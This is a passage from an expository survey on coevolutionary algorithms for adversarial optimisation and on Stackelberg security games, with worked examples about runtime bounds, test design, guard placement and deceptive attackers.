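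Lehre proves that this method is fast on some BILINEAR games. His proof covers games where $\alpha - \varepsilon$ is at least 0.8 and $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon$, for a constant tolerance $\varepsilon$. This excludes the ten-bit game. The population size $\lambda$ must be at least $2000 \ln n$. The target is any pair of a candidate with fewer than $\beta n$ 1s and a test with between $(\alpha - \varepsilon)n$ and $\alpha n$ 1s. The probability of needing more than a constant times $r\lambda^3 n$ comparisons is at most about $1/r$. For fixed $r$ and the smallest allowed population, this number of comparisons grows like $n (\log n)^3$.

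Each extra 1-bit in a candidate changes the payoff by $|y| - \alpha n$, and each extra 1-bit in a test changes it by $|x| - \beta n$. For $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in this range, random tests have about $n/2$ 1-bits, well below $\alpha n$, so candidates do better by losing 1-bits. Most candidates start with more than $\beta n$ 1-bits, so the tests lose 1-bits too. Once enough candidates fall below $\beta n$, the tests do better by adding 1-bits, and their count of 1-bits rises towards $\alpha n$. Lehre says his method of proof is the reason for the restriction on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and reports that in his experiments PDCoEA, with suitable settings, found the exact maximin point for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

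The constants in the bound are enormous. Take $n = 100$, $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The population must have at least 9,211 members, and with a mutation rate near the middle of the allowed range, the bound for a 90% chance of success is about $10^{17}$ comparisons. The algorithm may be far faster than that, since the theorem only rules out its being slower. The target is also loose. The maximin candidate has five 1s and guarantees −450, but a candidate with no 1s also counts as a solution and guarantees −500. (That is still a good result, since a candidate with a hundred 1s guarantees only −9,000.)

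The proof also requires a very low mutation rate. The average number of flipped bits per copy, $\chi$, must stay below about 0.012, so fewer than one copy in 80 differs from its parent.

Lehre proves the opposite result for high mutation rates. If $\chi$ is above about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, PDCoEA almost certainly needs exponential time on every problem that does not have too many solutions. PDCoEA compares only two pairs at a time, so it selects even the best string fewer than two times per generation on average. Mutation leaves a copy unchanged with probability about $e^{-\chi}$, which is one half when $\chi = \ln 2$. Above that rate, a good string leaves less than one intact copy on average, and the population loses it. A common default in evolutionary algorithms, one flipped bit per string, is above this threshold. Neither theorem applies when $\chi$ is between 0.012 and 0.69.

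### An arms race on DIAGONAL

Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution*, compare coevolution with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on a game inspired by Hillis's sorting networks. Every test in this game, DIAGONAL, is simply pass or fail. Candidates and tests are strings of $n$ bits, and a candidate passes if it has at least as many 1s as the test:

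$$g(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |y| \leq |x| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Only the candidate with $n$ 1s passes every test, and the test with $n$ 1s is the hardest. The goal is to find a candidate string and a test string that together are missing fewer than $\varepsilon n$ 1s.

The ordinary algorithm treats the candidate and the test as two halves of one string. In each generation, it makes $\lambda$ mutated copies of this string and keeps the copy with the highest payoff. Lehre and Lin prove that this algorithm needs exponential time with overwhelming probability, for any constant $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, any polynomial $\lambda$ and any constant mutation rate $\chi$ up to 1.

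This algorithm can raise its score by making the test easier, so its score doesn't favor hard tests. Once the candidate passes, the score is 1 and can't improve, so all passing pairs tie and the search drifts at random. Random mutation tends to move a string towards equal numbers of 0s and 1s. For example, a string with eighty 1s and twenty 0s loses 1s four times as often as it gains them. This drift keeps the search away from the target.

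The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an algorithm that picks its own test and tries to pass it isn't solving the maximin problem. A better baseline would score each candidate on a sample of random tests. That baseline would also stall, because with $n = 100$ a candidate with seventy 1s fails only about one random test in 60,000.

The coevolutionary version alternately changes one candidate and one test. Suppose both have forty 1s, so the candidate passes. On the test's turn, the algorithm makes $\lambda$ mutated copies of the test and keeps one that the candidate fails, which must have at least forty-one 1s. On the candidate's turn, the algorithm keeps a mutated copy of the candidate that passes the new test, so the candidate also reaches at least forty-one. A pass-or-fail score is enough because the test is always close to the limit of what the candidate can pass.

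Lehre and Lin prove that this algorithm reaches the target in expected polynomial time if the mutation rate is low enough and $\lambda$ is large enough. A low mutation rate stops either side from jumping far ahead. Overtaking the opponent gets harder as the strings fill up with 1s, but a large $\lambda$ makes it likely that at least one copy does so on each turn. If none does, all the copies tie and the algorithm chooses among them at random.

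Lehre and Lin start their proof from two strings of 0s to simplify the analysis. This start is as far from the target as possible, but it conveniently puts the two sides exactly level. Two random strings of 100 bits would differ by five or six 1s on average, and at a low mutation rate, the side behind would need many copies to catch up.

### Reciprocal LeadingOnes and random opponents

In DIAGONAL, a candidate that passes a hard test also passes every easier one. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) studies Reciprocal LeadingOnes, a game that requires many separate skills. In each of its $n$ rounds, the challenger picks one of two positions and the responder makes one of two replies. The players swap roles only if the reply is wrong. Whoever is the responder after the last round wins, so the first responder can always win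 by replying correctly in every round.

In each of $n$ rounds, a strategy specifies which challenge to make and how to reply to each of the two possible challenges, so it consists of $3n$ choices. It is optimal only if all $2n$ replies are correct, but a single game can test at most $n$ of them.

Benford and Lehre analyse Tournament UMDA, an algorithm that stores a probability for every choice instead of a population of parents. In each generation it samples $\mu$ pairs of strategies, plays the two in each pair against each other, and collects the winners. It then sets the probability of each choice to its frequency among the winners, within limits that keep the probability from reaching 0 or 1.

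They also add an operator that preserves diversity. For a choice with probability $p$, the operator has probability $c\,p(1-p)$ of replacing that choice in a winning strategy with a coin toss. With $c = 0.05$, this happens 1.25% of the time when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.05% of the time when $p = 0.99$. The operator therefore has its strongest effect on choices the algorithm has not yet settled.

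With high probability, the algorithm finds an optimal strategy within $O(n^2 \log^3 n)$ games. The best earlier bound was $O(n^5 \log^2 n)$. Benford and Lehre also show that the same algorithm needs at least $n^2 \log n$ games with high probability, so the upper bound can't be far from the truth for the populations they consider. Those populations are huge. The proof requires $c \leq 1/600$ and $\mu$ of at least

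$$\frac{(K+4)\,10^5}{c^2}\, n \log n,$$

where $n^{-K}$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $n = 100$, $K = 1$ and $c = 1/600$, that is about $8 \times 10^{13}$ pairs per generation.

#### How strong opponents provide information

The algorithm learns the game from the last round backwards. If most strategies in the population already reply correctly in the last 20 rounds, whoever enters those rounds as the responder will probably win. The reply in the round just before them therefore often decides the game, so selection can favour the correct reply there. The same process can then repeat for each earlier round, back to the first.

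This requires both varied challengers and skilled responders. If almost every challenger picked the same position, selection would depend little on the reply to the other one, so a strategy with a bad reply there could spread. The proof therefore keeps the probability of each challenge between 1/8 and 7/8 in the rounds that the population has already learned.

Uniformly random opponents are as varied as possible, but they reply correctly only half the time. A strategy that has mastered the last 20 rounds always wins if it enters them as the responder. If it enters as the challenger, a random opponent wins only by replying correctly 20 times in a row, which has a chance of less than one in a million. Learning an earlier round can therefore raise the strategy's win rate by less than one in a million, and the possible gain shrinks with each further round it masters.

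Benford and Lehre prove an exponential lower bound for any evolutionary algorithm that scores strategies only by games against uniformly random opponents. For every such algorithm, some relabelled version of the game gives it at most a $2^{-n/8}$ chance of finding an optimal strategy in fewer than $2^{n/8}$ games. The bound holds for every version if the algorithm starts from a uniformly random strategy and treats all bits alike. $2^{n/8}$ is only about 5,800 games at $n = 100$, but about $10^{15}$ at $n = 400$.

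#### What the diversity operator did in experiments

Benford and Lehre tested Tournament UMDA with and without the operator on six games. For each version and game, they did 100 runs at each of several population sizes between 100 and 10,000 and kept the size that needed the fewest evaluations on average.

| Game | Average evaluations without the operator | With the operator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
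| Reciprocal LeadingOnes | 106,000 | 55,300 | 48% |
| Turning Turtles | 109,000 | 57,600 | 47% |
| Chomp | 13,800 | 6,200 | 55% |
| Silver Dollar | 165,000 | 134,000 | 19% |
| Subtraction Nim | 26,000 | 24,000 | 8% |

The sixth game was tic-tac-toe, where the operator cut the number of evaluations needed by about half. All six differences were statistically significant. Tournament UMDA also beat seven other coevolutionary algorithms, including PDCoEA, on every game. Most of those algorithms did not always find optimal play, and needed millions of evaluations when they did.

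On larger versions of Reciprocal LeadingOnes, the number of evaluations grew roughly as $n^{2.14}$ without the operator and $n^{1.54}$ with it. The second growth rate is below the theorem's lower bound of $n^2 \log n$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiments used much smaller populations than it requires and set $c = 0.05$, thirty times the largest value in the proof. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the operator helps on these games, but they don't test the theorem.

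### Free lunches in games

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no method of ordinary optimisation beats another on average over all possible problems. In 2005 they found that games can be an exception. Lehre and Lin, in *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation*, call this a "free lunch" for the maximin solution concept, meaning that some algorithms outperform others on average over all payoff functions.

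For example, suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and each can pass or fail each of two tests. There are 16 possible tables of results, and in seven of them at least one candidate passes both tests. A method may make two evaluations and must then name a candidate.

- The first method tries A on Test 1 and, if it passes, on Test 2. It names A if A passes both tests, and otherwise names B.
- The second method tries both candidates on Test 1 and names one that passes, choosing A if both do.

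The first method finds a candidate that passes both tests in all seven tables that contain one. The second does so in only six, because it picks A when A passes only Test 1 and B passes both. Once a candidate fails one test, its worst case is known and testing it further is useless, so a method that takes this into account does better on average.

Lehre and Lin reach the opposite conclusion. They consider zero-sum games with equally many candidates and tests and a single pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which neither side randomises. The class of games must stay the same when the rows or columns of the payoff tables are reordered. They prove that, for such a class, every algorithm evaluates the same average number of distinct pairs before it first uses either the equilibrium candidate or the equilibrium test.

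The two results are compatible because they measure different things. In the maximin setting, a method is scored on the guarantee of the candidate it names, and it needn't find that candidate's worst test. In Lehre and Lin's setting, the target includes both a candidate and a test, and a candidate with a nearly optimal guarantee gets no credit. The evaluation count also stops when the method enters the right row or column of the table, whether or not the method can detect this.

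The theorem is too broad as stated. In a 3×3 table where the equilibrium is equally likely to be in any cell, a method that evaluates cells down the diagonal needs 14/9 evaluations on average to reach the equilibrium's row or column, while one that evaluates cells along the first row needs 15/9. The proof removes the row and column of each evaluated pair, so it works only for methods that use a new candidate and a new test every time.

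Changing how search effort is measured also restores the free lunch. Suppose the method has to evaluate the equilibrium pair itself, and it has already found that $g(x_1, y_1) = 5$ and $g(x_2, y_2) = 3$. Then $(x_2, y_1)$ can't be an equilibrium. An equilibrium payoff is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, so this one would have to be both at most 3 and at least 5. A method that skips such pairs is never slower than an otherwise identical method that doesn't, and is sometimes faster.

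### Lower bounds for every algorithm

In the same paper, Lehre and Lin prove lower bounds on query complexity. The most general one counts possible answers. Suppose payoffs take at most $k$ values and every pair $(x, y)$ is the unique pure equilibrium of some game in the class. Each evaluation has at most $k$ outcomes, so a few evaluations can't distinguish among many possible equilibria. The query complexity is at least

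$$\lceil \log_k |\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y}| \rceil - 1.$$

If both sides have ten-bit strategies and each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, search needs 12 evaluations for about a million pairs of strategies.

The bound is much higher if the class includes all $n \times n$ tables with a unique pure equilibrium. Every randomised algorithm then needs at least $(n+1)/2$ evaluations on average for some table. Lehre and Lin derive this from their no-free-lunch theorem, but a direct argument avoids the problem with that theorem. Suppose the column containing the equilibrium is known in advance. That column has a single 0, in an unknown row, and −1 everywhere else, while all entries in other columns are 1. The 0 is the only equilibrium, and a search can do no better than check the column's entries one by one until it finds the 0, which takes $(n+1)/2$ evaluations on average if every row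 is equally likely.

The $n$ in this bound is the number of strategies, not the number of bits. If the strategies are 100-bit strings, the table has $2^{100}$ rows, so the bound is about $6 \times 10^{29}$ evaluations. A search can succeed on a table of that size only if it can use some structure in the game.

Two classes of games on $n$-bit strings show how much a game's structure affects the number of evaluations search needs. In both, an unknown pattern of flipped bits disguises the strings, so a search method can't simply submit the known answer.

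The query complexity of DIAGONAL with this disguise is $\Theta(n)$. Some algorithm solves every version with a number of evaluations proportional to $n$, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

Search needs exponentially many evaluations, $e^{\Omega(n)}$, for a class called PLATEAU. In PLATEAU, the payoff doesn't depend on the candidate if the number of 1s in the undisguised candidate is within $\delta n/2$ of $n/2$. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.4$, more than 9,999 out of 10,000 candidates are in this region. Evaluating them reveals nothing about where the good candidates are, and the disguise prevents a search method from deliberately choosing candidates outside the region.

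Lehre and Lin also state a bound of $e^{\Omega(n)}$ for all games on $n$-bit strings with two payoff values and a unique pure equilibrium, but no such games exist. With only two values, a pure equilibrium requires either a candidate that passes every test or a test that every candidate fails, and either one forms an equilibrium with any opponent. (For the same reason, the equilibrium of DIAGONAL is not unique, although Lehre and Lin say it is.) Exponentially hard two-valued games are still easy to find. If one unknown candidate passes every test and all others fail every test, a search can only guess which candidate that is.

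#### Continuous games

These lower bounds apply to search that uses only payoffs. Many methods for continuous problems also use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the payoff rises fastest. If BILINEAR's two bit counts could be any real numbers, its payoff would be linear in each, making it about the simplest kind of continuous game.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis showed in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2021) that gradients are not enough in general to find min-max points efficiently. They studied smooth payoff functions, without assuming convexity, and looked for approximate local min-max points, where neither side can improve much by a small move. Such points always exist if the approximation is coarse enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This means it is as hard as a large family of problems that always have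 solutions but no known polynomial-time algorithm, including computing a mixed Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game.

They also proved a bound on queries that depends on no unproven assumption. Any algorithm that sees only the function's values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, the inverse of the allowed error, and two measures of how sharply the function can vary. Finding an approximate local minimum of a single function under the same conditions takes only a polynomial number, so the difficulty comes from the opponent. However, the proof uses constraints that tie the two players' choices together, so it does not directly cover games in which each side chooses freely.

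### From toy games to practical search

The fast results all come from very regular games. BILINEAR and DIAGONAL depend only on the number of 1s in each string, and Reciprocal LeadingOnes repeats the same small unit $n$ times. Someone who could read the rules would not need coevolution for any of them. Benford and Lehre point out that optimal play in games like theirs can be computed in time proportional to the number of positions, if the whole game graph is available. The results describe how many evaluations search needs when the rules are hidden. That assumption is realistic for many practical problems, but the rules of those problems are usually less regular.

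DIAGONAL also leaves out much of what makes Hillis's problem hard. All its tests lie on one scale of difficulty, so rankings can't be circular and a candidate can't improve on one test by getting worse at another. In Hillis's problem, two sorting networks may each sort an input that the other fails to sort. The polynomial bound on DIAGONAL shows that coevolution can succeed despite a score that is only pass or fail, but it doesn't show how much of Hillis's improvement came from his parasites.

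In both DIAGONAL and Reciprocal LeadingOnes, random tests become useless once the candidates are fairly good, while opponents of similar strength keep providing information. The same is probably true in many games where weaknesses are rare. But a designer can't use the bounds for these two problems to predict how many evaluations an actual search will need, or even whether it will take polynomial time.

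An algorithm can also find a solution and then lose it. Lehre and Lin (2024), in *Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms*, study RLS-PD, a local search on BILINEAR that uses the same dominance relation as PDCoEA. They prove that the time it takes to find the equilibrium is very consistent from run to run, and that it later forgets the equilibrium after an equally consistent time. Runtime is usually measured only until the algorithm first finds the equilibrium, so a good runtime doesn't show whether the algorithm will still have it when the run stops. Lehre and Lin's no-free-lunch paper cites a 2023 result that a simple archive is enough to prevent this forgetting.

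The runtime bounds above also assume exact payoffs. Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, allows random noise, but at the price of storing an estimate for every entry of an $m \times m$ table. Lin's algorithm adds a random bonus to each estimate, usually upwards and larger for entries it has seen less often, and plays the best mixture for the resulting table. Over $T$ rounds, its expected total shortfall from the equilibrium payoff is at most

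$$2\sqrt{2cTm^2\log(2T^2m^2)},$$

where $c$ is a setting of at least 8. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. For payoffs between 0 and 1, though, the total shortfall can never exceed $T$ anyway. If both sides have ten-bit strategies, so that $m = 1{,}024$, the bound becomes smaller than $T$ only after about four billion rounds.

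## Announcing a test to an opponent who responds: security games

The search methods in the last section could try any number of pairs before anyone relied on the result. A police force or an examination board works less privately, so opponents can watch it for months, work out its habits and respond.

The standard model of this situation is the Stackelberg security game. A defender commits to a set of probabilities for guarding various targets. An attacker learns the probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and attacks wherever its expected payoff is highest. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2023), in *Coevolution of players strategies in security games*, list several practical uses, including dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, coast guard patrols in Boston Harbor and the prevention of poaching in a Ugandan national park. If two targets are equally attractive, the usual convention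 is that the attacker picks the one that suits the defender. (The defender can normally bring this about by adjusting the probabilities very slightly.)

### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker. An attack on a guarded target fails, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Chance that the guard is at the first target | Expected loss if the attacker picks the first | Expected loss if it picks the second | Result |
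|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best fixed placement guards the first target, and the defender loses 1. If the defender instead guards that target with probability $p$, the two attacks are worth $3(1-p)$ and $p$, which are equal at $p = 3/4$. The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses. The last column lists the worst-case loss for each commitment, so a search over commitments has a stable scoring target, for the same reason as in the maximin games above.

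Now suppose an exam can cover only one of two topics, and each student skips one. The examiner loses 3 if a student never learns the first topic and 1 if a student never learns the second. If the exam covers the topic a student skipped, the student has to go back and learn it, and the examiner loses nothing. An examiner who announces the first topic loses 1, because every student skips the second. Examining the first topic with probability 3/4 reduces the expected loss to 0.75.

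The examiner can publish the probabilities but has to keep the draw secret. If the attacker in the guard game finds out each morning where the guard is, it takes the second target three days in four and the first on the other day, for an average loss of $3/4 \times 1 + 1/4 \times 3 = 1.5$, which is worse than leaving the guard at the first target permanently. A random test can therefore perform worse than a fixed test that everybody knows if its draws leak.

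### When the follower's interests are not opposed

Unlike someone guarding against burglars, the designer of a test usually wants the other side, whether students, employees or regulated firms, to do good work. Their payoffs are also rarely the exact opposite of the designer's.

This changes the value of commitment. Suppose a teacher gains 4 if a student studies and loses 1 by setting a test. The student loses 1 by studying and 2 by taking a test unprepared. Once the student has decided whether to study, setting a test only makes the teacher worse off, so a teacher who makes no commitment never sets one. The student expects this and doesn't study, and the teacher gets 0. A teacher who commits to a test every time gets 3. Committing to a coin toss gets the teacher 3.5 on average, because a 50% chance of losing 2 is just enough to make studying worthwhile.

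The commitment has to be credible. When the coin flip results in a test, the student has already studied, and the teacher would gain 1 by cancelling. If the teacher cancels too often, students will soon stop studying. The defender in the guard game isn't tempted to deviate, since 3/4 is also its best strategy without commitment.

A defender who can randomise does at least as well by committing first as in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its equilibrium strategy. Żychowski and Mańdziuk write that the attacker benefits when the defender moves first, which is true if the defender can only choose a fixed placement.

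A leader may also be able to promise payments. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. In the classroom example, suppose a test lowered an unprepared student's payoff by only 0.5. No frequency of testing would then make studying worthwhile, but a promise to pay 1 for studying would, and the teacher would still gain 3. This works only if the teacher can tell, without a test, who studied.

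### When secrecy helps and when it harms

Secrecy about the draw helped in the guard game because the attacker had to choose one target. Students, however, usually decide topic by topic how much to learn, so uncertainty about the test can discourage them from studying at all. Lazear (*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, 2006) treats this as the same problem as deterring drivers from speeding. He concludes that the best rules depend on how much effort learning and monitoring take, and that the tester should announce exactly what the test requires when people find learning hard.

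For example, suppose an exam covers two of ten equally important topics, and knowing an examined topic is worth 10 units of effort to a student. If the topics are secret, each has a one in five chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 2 units. Students who need 1 unit of effort to learn a topic will learn all ten, and students who need 8 will learn none. If the examiner announces the two topics, both kinds of student will learn only those two. Secrecy produces more knowledge on average only if more than a fifth of the class need just 1 unit per topic.

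The examiner can also announce part of the test. Suppose each topic takes a student 4 units of effort to learn. The student learns nothing if the test is secret and two topics if it is fully announced. But if the examiner publishes a list of four topics and tests two of them at random, learning each one is worth 5 units to the student, who therefore learns all four. The best list is the longest one the student will still learn.

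The same calculation applies to police patrols. The ten topics become ten stretches of road, the two questions become two patrol cars, and the effort of learning becomes the time a driver loses by keeping to the limit. If two cars can't deter speeding on all ten stretches, the police can at least deter it on two by announcing where the cars are.

Police can also concentrate their effort in time. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that when police want to minimise crime, the best strategy can include short periods of unusually heavy surveillance at random times. Suppose there are enough officers to catch 10% of speeding drivers every day, and drivers slow down only if their chance of being caught is at least 20%. Spreading the officers evenly deters nobody, while doubling them on half the days deters speeding on those days. This works only if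 drivers know when a crackdown is on, because otherwise they would respond to the average chance of 10%.

#### Hiding how the score weighs two tasks

A designer can hide the weights in a score as well as the test cases. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer doesn't know, and wants effort on both. With transparent pay, the worker has a reason to concentrate on the easy task. An opaque scheme leaves the worker uncertain which task will pay more.

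For example, suppose a worker can divide ten units of work between two tasks, and each unit pays 1. The worker will put all ten into the easier task. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is done decides which task pays 2 per unit and which pays nothing. Putting all ten units into one task earns either 20 or 0, while putting five into each earns 10 for certain. Both average 10, so a worker who dislikes risk will lean towards an even split, provided one task is not much harder than the other.

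This depends on the worker's attitude to risk, which did not matter in the exam example. A worker who cares only about average pay would still choose the easier task. The employer may also have to pay more to make the uncertainty acceptable, since a worker who does six units of one task and four of the other earns either 12 or 8. Ederer and colleagues find conditions under which opaque schemes are still better than transparent ones, and even remove all the loss caused by the worker's private knowledge.

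#### Unpredictable schedules

An effect credited to randomness can also have another cause. Winterrose and Carter (2014), in *Strategic Evolution of Adversaries Against Temporal Platform Diversity Active Cyber Defenses*, evolved attackers against a defender who switched between two operating systems. In each of 365 matches, the attacker put one unit of work into an exploit for one of the systems, and an exploit took about 100 units to complete. Every defender used each system about half the time. The attackers did better against defenders who switched once, halfway through, than against defenders who could switch in every match.

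A rough calculation suggests that block length matters more than predictability. One of the frequent switchers alternated between the systems, which is perfectly predictable, and one of the defenders with long blocks chose the order at random. Against a single switch, an attacker can finish the first exploit after 100 matches and use it for the next 82, then use the second in the last 165, for 247 successes. With strict alternation, the first exploit works in only half of the next 100 matches, so the total is about 215. A random order with the same frequencies would give about the same result as strict alternation.

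### Computing the best commitment

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader facing one known follower can compute the best random commitment in polynomial time. For each response the follower could make, the leader finds the commitment with the highest payoff for itself among those that make that response the follower's best. Each search is a linear program (maximising a linear formula subject to linear constraints), which fast algorithms can solve. The leader then chooses the commitment with the highest payoff overall.

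In the guard game, the attacker chooses the first target only if $p \leq 3/4$. Within that range, the defender's loss of $3(1-p)$ is lowest at $p = 3/4$. The attacker chooses the second target only if $p \geq 3/4$, and the defender's loss of $p$ is again lowest at $p = 3/4$. Finding the leader's best strategy this way is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, because it only requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

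The problem becomes NP-hard when there are several types of follower and the leader doesn't know which it will meet. (No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.) Each type can respond differently to the same commitment, so the leader has to consider combinations of responses. With 20 types and ten possible attacks, there are $10^{20}$ combinations.

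Polynomial time here means polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which may be enormous. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to assign ten guards to a hundred targets. If each guard can protect any single target, the defender can work with a hundred coverage probabilities, one per target, instead of considering every assignment. This shortcut can fail when one guard covers several targets, and the problem then usually becomes NP-hard.

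#### Exams with leaked questions

Exams have a similar division between easy and hard cases. In *Game-Theoretic Question Selection for Tests*, Li and Conitzer (2017) consider a tester who draws questions from a leaked question bank. Each type of test taker finds certain questions hard and can memorise the answers to a limited number of them. Memorising improves their answers but not their mastery of the subject, so it resembles falsification but is milder.

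The tester and the test taker may care about the result to different degrees, but multiplying a test taker's payoffs by a constant does not change what they should memorise. Li and Conitzer use this to turn the game into a zero-sum one, so the tester's best commitment is a maximin strategy. They prove that the tester can compute this strategy in polynomial time if the test gives a score, but that computing it is hard in general for pass-or-fail tests.

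A test taker's expected score depends only on how often each question appears, but their chance of passing depends on which questions appear together. Suppose a test draws two questions from a pool of four, and a test taker can memorise two, can't answer the others, and must get both right to pass. One tester asks either questions 1 and 2 or questions 3 and 4, with equal probability. Another picks any two at random. Under both schemes, each question appears half the time and the test taker misses one on average. But someone who memorises questions 1 and 2 passes half the time under the first scheme and only one time in six under the second.

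A pass-or-fail test is computationally hard to design even if nobody can memorise anything. If each unqualified type has two questions it can't answer, the tester has to find a short list of questions that includes at least one from each pair. This is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem about networks. If the test has only one question, the problem can again be solved in polynomial time, and the tester always has an optimal strategy that draws the question from a subset of the questions with equal probability. The guard game needed unequal probabilities because its targets differed in value.

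The result also depends on who commits first. Li and Conitzer give an example with two questions, a one-question test and two types of test taker, each able to memorise one answer. A pass is worth 1 to the first type and 100 to the second, but the tester cares far more about stopping the first. If the tester commits first, it asks each question half the time, and the test takers' average payoff is 25.25. If the test takers could commit first, the first type would memorise question 1 and the second type question 2. The tester would then ask question 2 to stop the first type, so the second type would always pass and the average payoff would rise to 50. A coaching company might be able to commit first in this way by publicly fixing what it teaches each group.

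In simulations, Li and Conitzer compared the optimal strategy with choosing questions uniformly at random. Uniform choice did fairly well when each type's hard questions were selected at random. When the questions were ordered by difficulty, so that anyone who could answer a hard one could answer all the easier ones, the optimal strategy usually had a payoff several times higher than uniform choice. A tester who assumed that nobody memorised anything did very badly in all cases. The test takers were computer-generated, and the method needs detailed statistics on what real test takers know and can memorise.

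#### Coevolution as a solver

Żychowski and Mańdziuk apply coevolution to multi-step security games, which are also NP-hard to solve. Their program, CoEvoSG, evolves a population of 200 randomized patrol strategies and another of 200 fixed attack plans, switching between the two every 20 generations. It scores each patrol strategy by the defender's payoff against the plan in the attack population that is best for the attacker.

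Scoring the attack plans was harder. When Żychowski and Mańdziuk scored each plan only against the best current patrol, the plans overspecialised and could no longer beat older patrols, as in the cycles described earlier. When they scored each plan by its best result against any of the 200 patrols, almost every plan got a high score by beating some weak patrol. The best compromise was to score plans against the ten best patrols and ten random ones.

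An exact method could solve some of the smaller games within 100 hours, which gives a check on the results:

| Game | Games solved exactly | CoEvoSG found the optimum | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipIt (control of a computer network) | 45 | 29 (64%) | 0.0137 |
| Warehouse (guarding a building) | 60 | 38 (63%) | 0.0023 |
| Search (several patrols looking for tracks) | 60 | 17 (28%) | 0.0102 |

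(The paper gives the second percentage as 68%, but 38 out of 60 is 63%.) The shortfalls look tiny because the payoffs are small. They are roughly 2%, 4% and 8% of the average optimal payoff.

CoEvoSG's running time hardly changed with the size of the game, mostly because its populations stay at 200, while the exact method's running time grew exponentially. In a larger game, 200 plans are a smaller share of the possible attacks, so the risk of missing the worst one may grow. None of the other methods finished the largest games within the time limit, so CoEvoSG's results on those games can't be compared with an independent result.

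### Learning what an attacker wants

The defender may not know the attacker's payoffs. *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) went beyond earlier work that assumed they were known. One approach is to learn from the attacker's responses. In the guard game, suppose the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values the first target relative to the second. If the attacker chooses the first target when the guard is there half the time, the guard probability that would make the attacker indifferent must be above 1/2, so the defender can try a higher one next. If the defender tries the midpoint of the remaining range each time, each response halves that range, and ten rounds narrow it to about 0.001.

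In 2015, Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia studied a harder version, in which the defender meets a sequence of attackers that an adversary chooses from a known list of types. They found algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the defender sees only which target each attacker chose. The defender can ignore most possible commitments. For example, if one type is indifferent at $p = 1/4$ and another at $p = 3/4$, only probabilities at or next to 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1 can be best, so an ordinary learning algorithm can choose among them.

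Both methods assume that each attacker does what is best for it in the current round. An attacker who will come back has a reason to behave differently, because its choices now affect how the defender will guard the targets later. (This is the problem that policy regret was designed to measure.)

### Attackers who imitate someone else

Suppose the defender's losses are still 3 and 1, but the attacker actually values the first target at 1 and the second at 3. A defender who knew this would put the guard at the first target just over a quarter of the time. The attacker would then choose the second target and gain about 0.75, and the defender would lose only about 0.25.

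The attacker can do better by acting as if it valued the first target at 3 and the second at 1. The defender learns these false values and guards the first target three quarters of the time. An attacker who held the false values would be indifferent between the targets, so the real attacker can choose the second without revealing its true values. It gains 2.25, three times as much as before, and the defender loses 0.75. The maximin strategy would have limited the defender's loss to the same 0.75 without any knowledge of the attacker.

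In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan et al.), the follower deceives in this way, by consistently behaving like a different type. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, a 2019 paper on security games that Jiarui Gan also co-wrote, found that the defender normally ends up learning a maximin strategy, as in the example. Thanh Nguyen and Haifeng Xu's experiments the same year also showed significant losses for defenders who learned from attackers imitating a different type.

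An attacker that eventually stops pretending can do more damage. If it prefers the first target but attacks the second for a long time, the defender may end up guarding the first with probability of only 1/4. A single attack on the first target then causes an expected loss of 2.25, three times the maximin loss.

#### Countermeasures

Gan and his co-authors propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy for responding to whatever it learns. Such a policy can remove the incentive to lie, though this may mean responding less than optimally to honest behaviour.

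Suppose there are only two types of attacker. The first values the targets at 1 and 3, and the second values them at 3 and 1. The defender announces that it will guard the first target 26% of the time against an attacker that behaves like the first type, and 74% of the time against one that behaves like the second. At 74%, the second type still strictly prefers the first target, so a first-type attacker imitating it must attack that target too, and gains only 0.26 instead of the 0.78 it would gain by behaving honestly. The second type has no reason to lie either. The defender loses 0.26 to the first type and 0.78 to the second, compared with 0.75 to either when it learns naively.

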